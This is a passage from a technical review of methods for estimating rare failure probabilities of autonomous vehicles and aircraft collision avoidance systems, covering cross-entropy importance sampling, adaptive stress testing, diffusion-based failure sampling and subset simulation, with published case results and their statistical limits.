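O'Kelly and colleagues attempted a much larger problem. They simulated about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six vehicles, one of which was the system under test. To model the other five drivers, they trained neural networks on video recordings of traffic on that road. One network generated driving actions, and a second classified actions as recorded or generated. Training rewarded the first network for actions that the second misclassified. They trained several such driver models and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the last layer of the network. For each simulation, they drew starting positions, angles and speeds, along with a new set of these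 numbers, which determined the style of driving. Each scenario had about 500 dimensions in total.

O'Kelly and colleagues scored each run by its shortest time to collision and estimated how often this fell below a threshold. The main comparison used a car that steered by lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, keeping the worst 1% each time, and the estimate took another 100,000 runs. Under the final proposal, other vehicles boxed the car in, those behind it drove 20% faster, and drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often. This produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For a second car, which also used a camera, the factor reached 18, and they summarise the gain as 2 to 20 times as many rare events. Their simulator also ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so they put the speed-up over road testing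 at 10 to 300 times per processor.

To check the estimates for the lidar car, they ran 1.3 million plain simulations. The table gives events per million runs, with one standard error:

| Time to collision below | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 cross-entropy runs | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
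| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the two lowest thresholds, the error ranges of the cross-entropy estimate and the plain-simulation baseline overlap, so there is no sign of a mistake. Plain simulation samples every failure region at its natural rate, so with enough runs it would reveal a large region that the proposal had missed. But the comparison is a weak test at these thresholds. The baseline at 0.14 seconds is based on only about 16 events. At 0.15 seconds, the 95% interval for the difference between the two estimates includes both zero and a shortfall of more than half the baseline rate.

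At 0.19 seconds the ranges do not overlap. The cross-entropy estimate is 19% too low, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, and at 0.20 seconds it is 12% too low. For the camera car, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% below those from 50,000 plain runs at all four thresholds tested. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the cross-entropy estimates better calibrated, but they had no larger baseline for that car. The comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds share the same runs. Still, a proposal that neglects some failures would produce low estimates like these.

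The runs used in the search also count, and they bring the total for the lidar estimate to 600,000. At the baseline rates, 600,000 plain runs would have given a smaller standard error at all four thresholds. At the 0.14-second threshold, it would have been about 4.5 per million instead of 8.9. The method did better on the camera car, where O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar car and the search took only 20,000 runs. Even counting those runs, the reported standard errors were smaller at three of the four thresholds than plain simulation would have given. A search is also more worthwhile if testers use the resulting proposal for many further runs.

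The choice of score affected which failures the search favoured. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car and ended the run at impact, so a sideswipe got a lower (more dangerous) score than a head-on or rear-end crash. Many of the events below the lowest thresholds were therefore sideswipes. A tester who cares most about high-speed frontal crashes would need a different score.

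### Small errors in many dimensions

The gain on Interstate 80 is much smaller than the factor of 7,000 in the one-disturbance example, which had a similar failure probability. One reason is that small fitting errors compound across disturbances. The worst 1% of 5,000 runs is 50 runs, and an average of 50 values has a random error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Misplacing the centre of a disturbance's distribution makes the weights more uneven, even if that disturbance has no effect on failures. If the disturbance is normally distributed, an error of δ standard deviations multiplies the average squared weight by e^(δ²), which is only 1.02 here. But for 500 independent disturbances, the combined factor is about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

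O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the proposal could move from the base distribution, mainly to keep the weights numerically stable. For example, the centre of each of the 404 driver parameters could shift by at most 0.01. These limits prevent the worst errors but also keep the proposal from concentrating on failures, which is probably much of the reason the gain was modest.

Kroese and colleagues demonstrated the problem by estimating a known probability, that of getting at least 48 heads from 80 coins that each have a 10% chance of heads. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. After a search of 50,000 draws, a typical estimate from another 50,000 was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an apparent relative error of 30%. They got 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, with an apparent error of 1%, by fitting the proposal in a single step to draws from the ideal proposal. A random walk that moves only between failing outcomes produced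 these draws without needing weights. Chan and Kroese (2010) had proposed a variant of the cross-entropy method whose performance does not worsen as the number of dimensions grows. But the random walk needs an explicit formula for the score, which a driving simulator does not supply.

### How a search settles on one region

When a proposal misses part of the ideal distribution, log(q*/q_θ) becomes very large there, which sharply increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But testers can calculate the divergence only from scenarios they have drawn, and each round makes scenarios far from the current proposal less likely to appear.

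Suppose the system fails above 4 and also below −3, as in one of the cases from the previous section, and that the failures below −3 come without warning. For example, a sensor might work normally down to −3 and then cut out, so runs just short of that point are scored as safe. In a first round of 1,000 runs, the testers expect one or two failures below −3, and there is a 26% chance of none. Even one or two would be only 1% or 2% of the kept runs, so the centre would still move to about 1.7. From there, the chance that a draw falls below −3 is about one in a million. The next rounds will almost certainly miss that region, and the search will end at 4.23 as before. The testers will then underestimate the failure probability as badly as in the earlier case. If the first round does contain failures below −3, the testers can avoid this error by following them up, because their natural frequency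 already shows that the region matters.

A single normal distribution is a poor proposal when failures lie on both sides, even if there is gradual warning on each. When failures lie above 4 and below −4, the kept runs come equally from both sides and average zero, so a proposal with a fixed spread never moves. If the testers refit the spread too, the search ends with a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4.23. This covers both regions, but about two thirds of its draws fall in the safe area between them. It needs about 1,750 runs for a relative error of 10%, whereas a mixture of two normal distributions needs 450. The waste can become much worse with more disturbances, because the space between the regions grows.

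### Mixtures and flows

A mixture gives the proposal several parts that the search can adjust separately. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the Michigan cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*. They split the range of each disturbance into pieces, fitted a separate distribution to each, and used the cross-entropy search to adjust both the distributions and the share of runs given to each piece. The crash probability was about 7.4 in 10 million cut-ins. To estimate it to within 20% at 80% confidence, the mixture needed 7,840 runs on average, compared with 12,320 for a single distribution and 55 million for plain simulation. The mixture therefore needed about 7,000 times fewer runs than plain simulation, or 1,700 times fewer counting the 24,000 search runs.

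Each piece's share needs a lower limit. If a round contains no failures from a piece, the refit sets that piece's share to zero and no later round can sample it, which biases the estimate. Huang and colleagues suggest a minimum share such as 1%, so that every piece can still be sampled, although sampling may still miss a narrow failure region inside a piece. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes a related method that fits a population of proposals. In numerical examples, it could outperform earlier population methods, especially in higher dimensions.

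A more recent remedy is to search in a different space. A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a complicated distribution and a simple one, usually a standard normal. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) trained flows on the outcomes of simulator runs, ran the cross-entropy search in the simple distribution's space, and mapped the results back. They compared this with a search in the original space. In the table, the error is the average over repeated trials, with its standard deviation, and coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated sample nearby.

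| Simulated system | Failure probability | Error, original space | Error, flow space | Coverage, original space | Coverage, flow space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | −54% ± 27% | +48% ± 8% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Drifting racecar | 0.62% | −1% ± 66% | −4% ± 1% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.43% | −100% ± 0% | −61.5% ± 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The flow's clearest success was on the racecar. The original search's estimates were nearly right on average but varied widely, while the flow's barely changed from run to run. On the F-16, the original search missed practically all failures, and the flow still missed about 60% of the failure probability. The flow's 20 trials agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error.

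These tests don't yet show that flows help with rare failures. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million simulator runs. At a failure probability of 0.43%, those runs would contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would estimate the probability with a relative error of about 1.5%. For failures too rare to appear in the training runs, the flow would have to be accurate in a part of the distribution where it had no training examples. Kruse and colleagues also specified two failure regions for each system in advance, either by hand or from failures in the training data. Their coverage figures therefore measure only how well a proposal represents failure regions that the testers already know.

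## What does adaptive stress testing find, and is it a probability?

Whereas the cross-entropy method fits a distribution to many failures, adaptive stress testing builds the single most likely failure, one time step at a time. It treats testing as a game between the system under test and a *learning agent*, a program that improves its choices by trial and error. At each step, the agent picks disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another driver's braking. The system reacts, and the agent receives a reward. Over thousands of simulated runs, the agent learns which sequences of disturbances earn the most reward. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning*.

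### The reward, term by term

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, built the reward from three terms:

- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a bonus R_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, the agent loses d, the *miss distance*. This is the testers' measure of how close the run came to failing, for example the distance between two aircraft at their closest approach.
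- At every earlier step, the agent receives log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the base density of the disturbance x_t, given the simulator's state s_t.

The total for a run is therefore

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R_E if the run fails, or Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d if it does not.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first part equals the log density of the whole sequence of disturbances. Every failure earns the same bonus, so the failing run with the highest total also has the highest density, which makes it the most likely failure. The miss distance guides the agent before it has found any failure, because a run that misses by 100 metres scores better than one that misses by 500.

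The argument holds only if every failing run outscores every safe one. Take three invented runs from the cut-in example, with R_E set to zero:

| Run | Log density | Outcome | Total reward | Total with a further penalty of 10,000 for safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-in | −20 | Misses by 15 m | −35 | −10,035 |
| Ordinary cut-in with a brief radar lapse | −32 | Collision | −32 | −32 |
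| Violent swerve three metres ahead | −60 | Collision | −60 | −60 |

Without the penalty, the safe run scores higher than the swerve, so an agent that had found only the swerve would go back to safe runs. The penalty puts both collisions above the safe run, with the likelier collision scoring highest. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a large penalty for this reason. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the search can settle on a failure that scores higher than similar ones but isn't the best overall.

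### Searching over random seeds

The agent may not have access to the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system that they had received as compiled software. They could not read or set the software's internal memory, so they could not save the simulation at a promising point and try several continuations from there.

Adaptive stress testing can control a simulator through random seeds. A *seed* is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. At each time step the agent picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbances from the base distribution. A list of seeds therefore fixes the entire run, and the search can return to any moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the list up to that point. The simulator needs to output only the density of each disturbance, whether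 a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. One simulated run goes as follows:

1. Start at the root and follow branches that earlier runs have tried. At each node, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Here Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is the number of runs that used it, and N is the number of runs that have passed through the node. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
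2. If a node has fewer than kN^α branches, try a new seed there instead. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a new node, pick all remaining seeds at random. Random seeds give disturbances from the base distribution, so the rest of the run is an ordinary simulation.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path.

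The search keeps the best run it has seen, and engineers can replay that run from its seeds to watch the failure happen.

Seeds also make the search clumsy, because neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances and the search cannot take a near miss and make one gust slightly stronger. A seed also fixes all the disturbances in a time step together. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. With two pedestrians, the tree search could not steer one into the car's path while leaving the other to walk normally. They compared it with a neural network that read the simulator's state and set each disturbance directly. In all three test scenarios, the network found collisions that needed smaller disturbances than those the tree search found.

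In two of those scenarios the network also used less than 1% as many simulation steps as the tree search. But Koren, Alsaif and colleagues had multiplied the tree search's average count by 100, to allow for repeating the search until they could trust the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three scenarios, compared with 0.8 to 1 million for the network. So a single search needed far fewer steps than the network in the second scenario, and 6 to 16 times as many in the other two.

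A network with a memory can work without seeing the full state, because it can use earlier observations to infer some of what is hidden. In November 2026, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues used one to test a ship's collision avoidance system (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*). They designed the method for simulations assembled from sealed models that different companies may supply. The network controls several other ships by choosing their next waypoints. Earlier agents that set a ship's accelerations directly produced jerky, unrealistic courses.

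### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the tree search to ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

The two-aircraft tests used 100 starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic, chosen to favour those likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Each search kept its starting position fixed and simulated 2,000 flights of up to 50 seconds. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. In 18 of the 100 searches, the best run ended in a near mid-air collision.

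Several of the 18 resulted from bad timing. In one, the system told the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The first aircraft therefore began its climb from below the other and flew towards it. The system reversed the instruction, but the reversal came too late because of the pilot's delay, and the near mid-air collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases an aircraft turned unusually fast, or suddenly climbed or dived towards one it was about to pass. Some pilots manoeuvred against the instruction during the delay before obeying it. Most of the 18 had more than one cause.

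Lee and colleagues judged many of these runs to be even rarer than their model implied. The real system warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, which discourages sudden manoeuvres, but the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. ACAS X could also intervene earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. Each search ran 1,000 simulations, and 25 of 100 searches found near mid-air collisions. The most useful finding concerned the messages that aircraft exchange in pairs to agree which will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others go around it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages and the system told them all to hold the same climb rate, so they closed in on each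 other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

The search results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the American standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### Why 18% is not a failure rate

The 18% is a *find rate*, the share of searches that found at least one failure. It depends on how long each search runs, even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system fails in one ordinary run in 10,000, and testers make each search from plain simulations alone. With 200 runs per search, 2% of the searches will contain a failure, compared with 18% for 2,000 runs and 86% for 20,000.

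In a real adaptive search, the find rate is an even less reliable guide to the failure rate, because the agent makes failures more likely by an unknown factor. When Lee and colleagues gave the tree search more computing time, it found more near mid-air collisions, while plain simulation with the same time found none. The starting positions also came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters. For comparison, ordinary simulation of nearly six million encounters put the rate for a later ACAS X prototype at 1.7 in 10,000. The 82 unsuccessful searches are also hard to interpret, because a collision may have been impossible from those positions or the search may have missed it.

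*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. It counted a failure whenever the software's length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle. In 5,000 runs each, adaptive stress testing produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method 24 and plain simulation 5. A further 5,000 routes from a database of real airways produced none. The failure rate was therefore 88% in the adaptive runs, compared with about 0.1% under the base distribution. The agent had learned to repeat failures it had already found, and many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row.

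Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured a much larger gap with a simulated lunar lander that has noisy sensors. They ran two billion plain simulations, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, and estimated a failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million. After training, adaptive stress testing made the same lander fail in 91% of runs. Treating 91% as the lander's failure probability would overstate it by a factor of 1.6 million.

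### Why a path density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues calculated a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. A density is a probability per unit of each disturbance, so its size depends on the units, and this figure does not mean that such an encounter happens once in 190 quadrillion flights. If the disturbance at each step is a climb rate, measuring it in feet per second instead of feet per minute makes its density 60 times larger. Over 36 steps, this change of units alone multiplies the density of the path by 60³⁶, or about 10⁶⁴.

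A path can have a tiny density without being unusual. In a scenario of 36 steps with one standard normal disturbance at each, the most likely path, in which every disturbance is zero, has a density of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A typical path has a density of about 7 × 10⁻²³. A density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ would be higher than that of 99.9% of the paths that plain simulation produces.

Lee and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It can rank paths with the same starting position, number of steps and types of disturbance. It is less reliable for comparing encounters, because it leaves out how common each starting position is and is a product of fewer densities when an encounter ends sooner. Some driving studies do not calculate a density. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, for example, rewarded the agent according to how far each disturbance lay from its average, measured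 in a generalised form of standard deviations.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is still informative about risk, because no other failure can be more likely. But even if the search has found that failure, its density limits the density of every other failure but doesn't limit how many failures there are. Suppose one system fails whenever a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, and another fails only when it lies between 4 and 4.001. Both have the same most likely failure, with the same density, but the second system's failure probability is about 240 times smaller.

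### Comparing two systems

Engineers replacing an old system often want to know whether the new one fails where the old one succeeds. Lee's group introduced a version of the search that looks for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds. As long as the two systems behave alike, they face identical disturbances. Once they give different instructions, the aircraft in the two simulations are in different states, and the same seed can lead to different disturbances.

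The agent gains the bonus R_E if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one fails. It also loses the new system's miss distance if the new system stays safe, and gains the old system's miss distance if the old one stays safe. The log densities of both runs are included in the total reward, so the search favours likely encounters that only the new system handles badly. The tree search needs no changes, because it treats the pair of simulators as one.

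In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and these came from ten starting positions. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued both an instruction to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply. It then strengthened the instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back toward each other. With TCAS, which issued no instruction, the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many needless alerts but leaves less time when vertical speeds are high.

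When Lee and colleagues reversed the roles, they found 39 runs, from 22 starting positions, in which only TCAS failed. In one of these, TCAS gave its first instructions just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed those instructions. Because of the pilots' delays, each response came too late, and the aircraft crossed three times before the near mid-air collision.

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the search produced 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, since ordinary simulation also shows ACAS X to be safer. This agreement is weak evidence because runs from the same starting position resemble each other, so the comparison depends mainly on 22 positions against 10. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The 39% also compares only how often the search found failures, so it does not measure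 how much safer ACAS X is. The individual encounters are more useful, because designers can see in them what they give up by alerting later.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Once an agent has found one way to cause a failure, it earns little extra reward for finding another, so it tends to repeat the same one. It also earns the full bonus for failures that no system could have prevented. Both problems appeared at the pedestrian crossing. In two of the three scenarios that Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. The third exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

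The published remedy is *reward augmentation*, which means adding terms to the reward that favour more useful failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried two such terms. The first replaces the fixed bonus with one that grows with the average distance between the new failure's trajectory and those of earlier failures. They tested it on a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked each search for 25 failures:

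| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for dissimilar failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the standard reward, every failure the search found involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. The search with the added term found two weaknesses in the driving software that the standard search had missed: braking late for a pedestrian and following too closely.

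The second term accounts for blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that specify safe distances and how a vehicle must respond in a dangerous situation. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. In the collisions found with the standard reward, the car was usually not at fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

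The blame rule narrows the definition of failure. Testers can still look for the most likely failure or estimate a failure probability under that definition, but the result depends on the rules' parameters, such as how hard a car should brake. The bonus for dissimilarity, by contrast, depends on what the search has already found, so an unlikely failure can outrank a likely one because it is new. The 15, 4 and 6 in the table do not show how common each type is.

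Moss and colleagues changed the reward differently, by adding the severity of the failure to its log density, so their search balanced likelihood against severity. They report that the failures it found were also more likely than those from plain simulation, but this comparison is hard to assess because the published ratios do not fit the formula they give.

### Sampling many failures with a diffusion model

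Delecki and colleagues addressed repetition by replacing the agent with a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the network sees data with increasing amounts of random noise added and learns to remove it. It can then turn pure noise into new examples that resemble the data. In *diffusion-based failure sampling*, the examples are sequences of disturbances:

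1. Draw sequences from the base distribution, run them, and score each by how close it came to failure.
2. Train the network to generate sequences that match a requested score.
3. Request scores between the current threshold and failure, and run the sequences that the network generates. Move the threshold to the score that separates off the worst runs, for example the worst 30%.
4. Retrain the network on the runs collected so far that were dangerous enough, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

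This resembles the cross-entropy search, but the network can represent failure regions of almost any shape. The retraining step also leaves out the importance weights that the cross-entropy method uses, so the network is not guaranteed to generate each failure mode as often as it really occurs.

Delecki and colleagues therefore compared the generated sequences with 1,000 failures from plain simulation. They gave each method the same number of simulator runs and measured its coverage of the real failures:

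| System and method | Runs that fail after training | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, diffusion model | 69% | 98% |

A cross-entropy search with two normal distributions found no failures of the lander and covered 34% of the F-16's failures. On the lander, the method with the most failing runs represented the real failures very poorly, because the agent had learned to repeat one kind of failure.

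*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) extends the comparison to sensor noise in driving. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures from two groups and too many from a rare third group.

### A commercial truck

Most of these driving studies tested simple driver models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). The researchers came from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, which also supported the work. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. The disturbance is an error in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

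| | Plain simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log density | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | 2.3 cents | 52 cents |

Both methods found collisions that 2,000 plain runs had missed, and did so with little computation. Despite its title, the study reports no importance weights or reweighted failure rate, so the only evidence about the rate comes from the plain runs. Those runs had no collisions, so by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the truck collides in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins under the assumed noise.

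Warner and colleagues' preliminary tests show that the 94.6% depends little on the truck. They trained the agent for 300 runs at a time with different settings, and the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100% with the same truck in the same scenario. With a penalty of 500 for runs without a collision, 45% of runs ended in one. Raising the penalty to 10,000 increased that share to 96%, but the average log density fell from −2,465 to −5,360, meaning the collisions were less plausible.

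The agent also failed to find the most likely failure. The log density of its collisions was on average 1,379 lower than that of the diffusion model's, which corresponds to a density about 10⁵⁹⁹ times smaller. Warner and colleagues add up log densities only until the collision, so differences in run length could explain part of the gap. But they also found disturbances that served no purpose. To cause a collision, the agent had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, yet it first shifted the position to the right, which made the run less likely.

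The agent's collisions were also very similar to each other. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns of variation in data, to sort 300 of the failures into three groups. They reconstructed a typical noise sequence for each group, and these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. When the cut-in was five metres closer or farther away, the trained agent still caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variation. Three reproducible patterns are easier for an engineer to work with than hundreds of separate crashes, but they are a poor sample of the ways the truck can fail.

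The diffusion model's 300 runs contained nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classify four of the collisions as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. But some of these four may have been avoidable. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, and a truck that brakes too late would produce the same pattern.

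All these results depend on a noise model that Warner and colleagues assumed rather than measured from a real sensor. They drew each position error from a normal distribution centred on zero. In the direction of travel, its standard deviation is one metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. A simple driver model crashed in 40% of plain runs under this noise. Warner and colleagues treat the distribution as a safety requirement, and argue that a truck whose sensors have smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

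That argument covers the size of the errors but not whether they persist from step to step. The model draws a new error at every step, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Over 100 steps at a distance of 50 metres, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and reaches half a metre in a given direction about once in 160 runs. A badly calibrated sensor that always places vehicles half a metre too far away has a small error at each step, but its average error is half a metre in every run. Such a sensor could meet the requirement and still cause collisions far more often than the noise model implies.

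## How is a failure probability estimated when a scenario unfolds over many steps?

To estimate a failure probability by importance sampling when a scenario has many steps, testers must weight each run as a whole. If they draw the disturbance x_t at each step from the proposal q, and s_t is the simulator's state at that step, the weight of the run is a product of ratios:

w = ∏ p(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t)

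*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that everything in the simulation except the sampled disturbances has the same probability under the original and proposal distributions, so it cancels out of the importance weight. Testers can therefore calculate the weight without knowing how the system works. But the weight is a product of many ratios, one for each step, and it can vary enormously even if each ratio is close to 1.

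### Ten thousand runs worth three

Suppose a scenario has 200 steps with one normally distributed disturbance at each, and the proposal shifts every disturbance by a fifth of a standard deviation. The logarithm of each step's likelihood ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.2. If these logarithms are independent, their sum, the run's log-weight, has a variance of 200 × 0.04 = 8. When log-weights are normally distributed with variance σ², N runs are equivalent to about N × e^(−σ²) equally weighted ones. Here 10,000 runs are equivalent to about three, and on average the heaviest 23 runs carry half of the total weight. The same 10,000 runs would be equivalent to about 180 with 100 steps and about 1,350 with 50. This loss is called *weight degeneracy*.

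The calculation covers all runs, but the estimate of a failure probability depends only on the weights of the runs that fail. Those weights can still be similar if every shift pushes the system towards failure, whereas shifts that have no effect on the outcome make them vary more. Suppose the system fails when the sum of the 200 disturbances is more than four standard deviations above its average. Shifting each disturbance by 0.28 then reproduces the earlier example with one disturbance and a threshold of 4, and about 450 runs still give a relative error of 10%.

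That damage can be very large. Suppose the detector in a camera-based braking system misses the car ahead in 1% of frames, independently, and a crash happens only if it misses three particular frames out of 100. The failure probability is then one in a million. If testers raise the miss rate to 50% in all 100 frames, an eighth of the runs crash. But a typical run also contains about 48 misses in the other 97 frames. Each of these misses multiplies the run's weight by 0.02 and each detection multiplies it by 1.98, so together the 97 irrelevant frames multiply it by about 10⁻⁶⁷. The estimate is unbiased only because of runs with very few misses in those frames, which are too rare for testers ever to see.

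Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, ran into this problem with a more realistic simulation. Their car followed another for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds until the lead car braked abruptly, and they counted any gap below 2 metres as a crash. When they set the detection rate to a flat 50%, 77 of 100 runs crashed, and they estimated a crash probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The estimate looked fairly stable, because its standard error over ten repetitions was only 18%, but with 1,000 runs it rose 18,000-fold, to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A better proposal gave an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

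### Six steps of one in ten

*Subset simulation* avoids importance weights by splitting a rare failure into a series of more common events. Testers define levels of increasing danger, such as smaller and smaller gaps between two cars, and estimate the chance of reaching each level from the one before. If each of six chances is one in ten, their product is one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the base distribution, run them, and score how close each came to failure.
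2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous 100 runs exceed.
3. Starting from those 100, generate 1,000 scenarios beyond the threshold. To do this, change the disturbances of a run slightly and simulate it again. If the new run is still beyond the threshold, accept it with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)). Otherwise, count the old run again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply the shares of runs that passed each level.

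Step 3 uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which samples from a distribution by making a series of small random changes. The acceptance rule keeps the scenarios in their natural proportions, so they need no weights.

With 1,000 independent runs per level, the relative error of each one-in-ten estimate is √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. If the levels are also independent, their squared errors add, so the relative error of the product over six levels is about √6 × 9.5%, or 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million for the same precision. Reducing the error to 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total. For a failure probability of one in a billion, a 10% error takes about 73,000 runs, compared with 100 billion plain runs.

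The runs are not independent, because the scenarios at each level are generated from 100 survivors and resemble them. If this similarity makes 1,000 runs only as informative as 250 independent ones, the error of the six-level estimate doubles to about 46%. The similarity can also cause the method to miss a failure region. In the earlier example of a sensor that cuts out without warning, nearly all the survivors lie on the side where the danger rises gradually, and small changes will not move them across the safe region to the other side.

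*Splitting* applies the same idea while a scenario is running. When a run first crosses a threshold, testers save the simulator's state and continue several copies with fresh disturbances. If they make ten copies at each of five thresholds, each failure at the end counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. This requires a simulator that can save its state or replay a run up to the crossing, and enough randomness after the crossing for the copies to diverge. If an early sensor fault already determines the outcome, all ten copies will end the same way.

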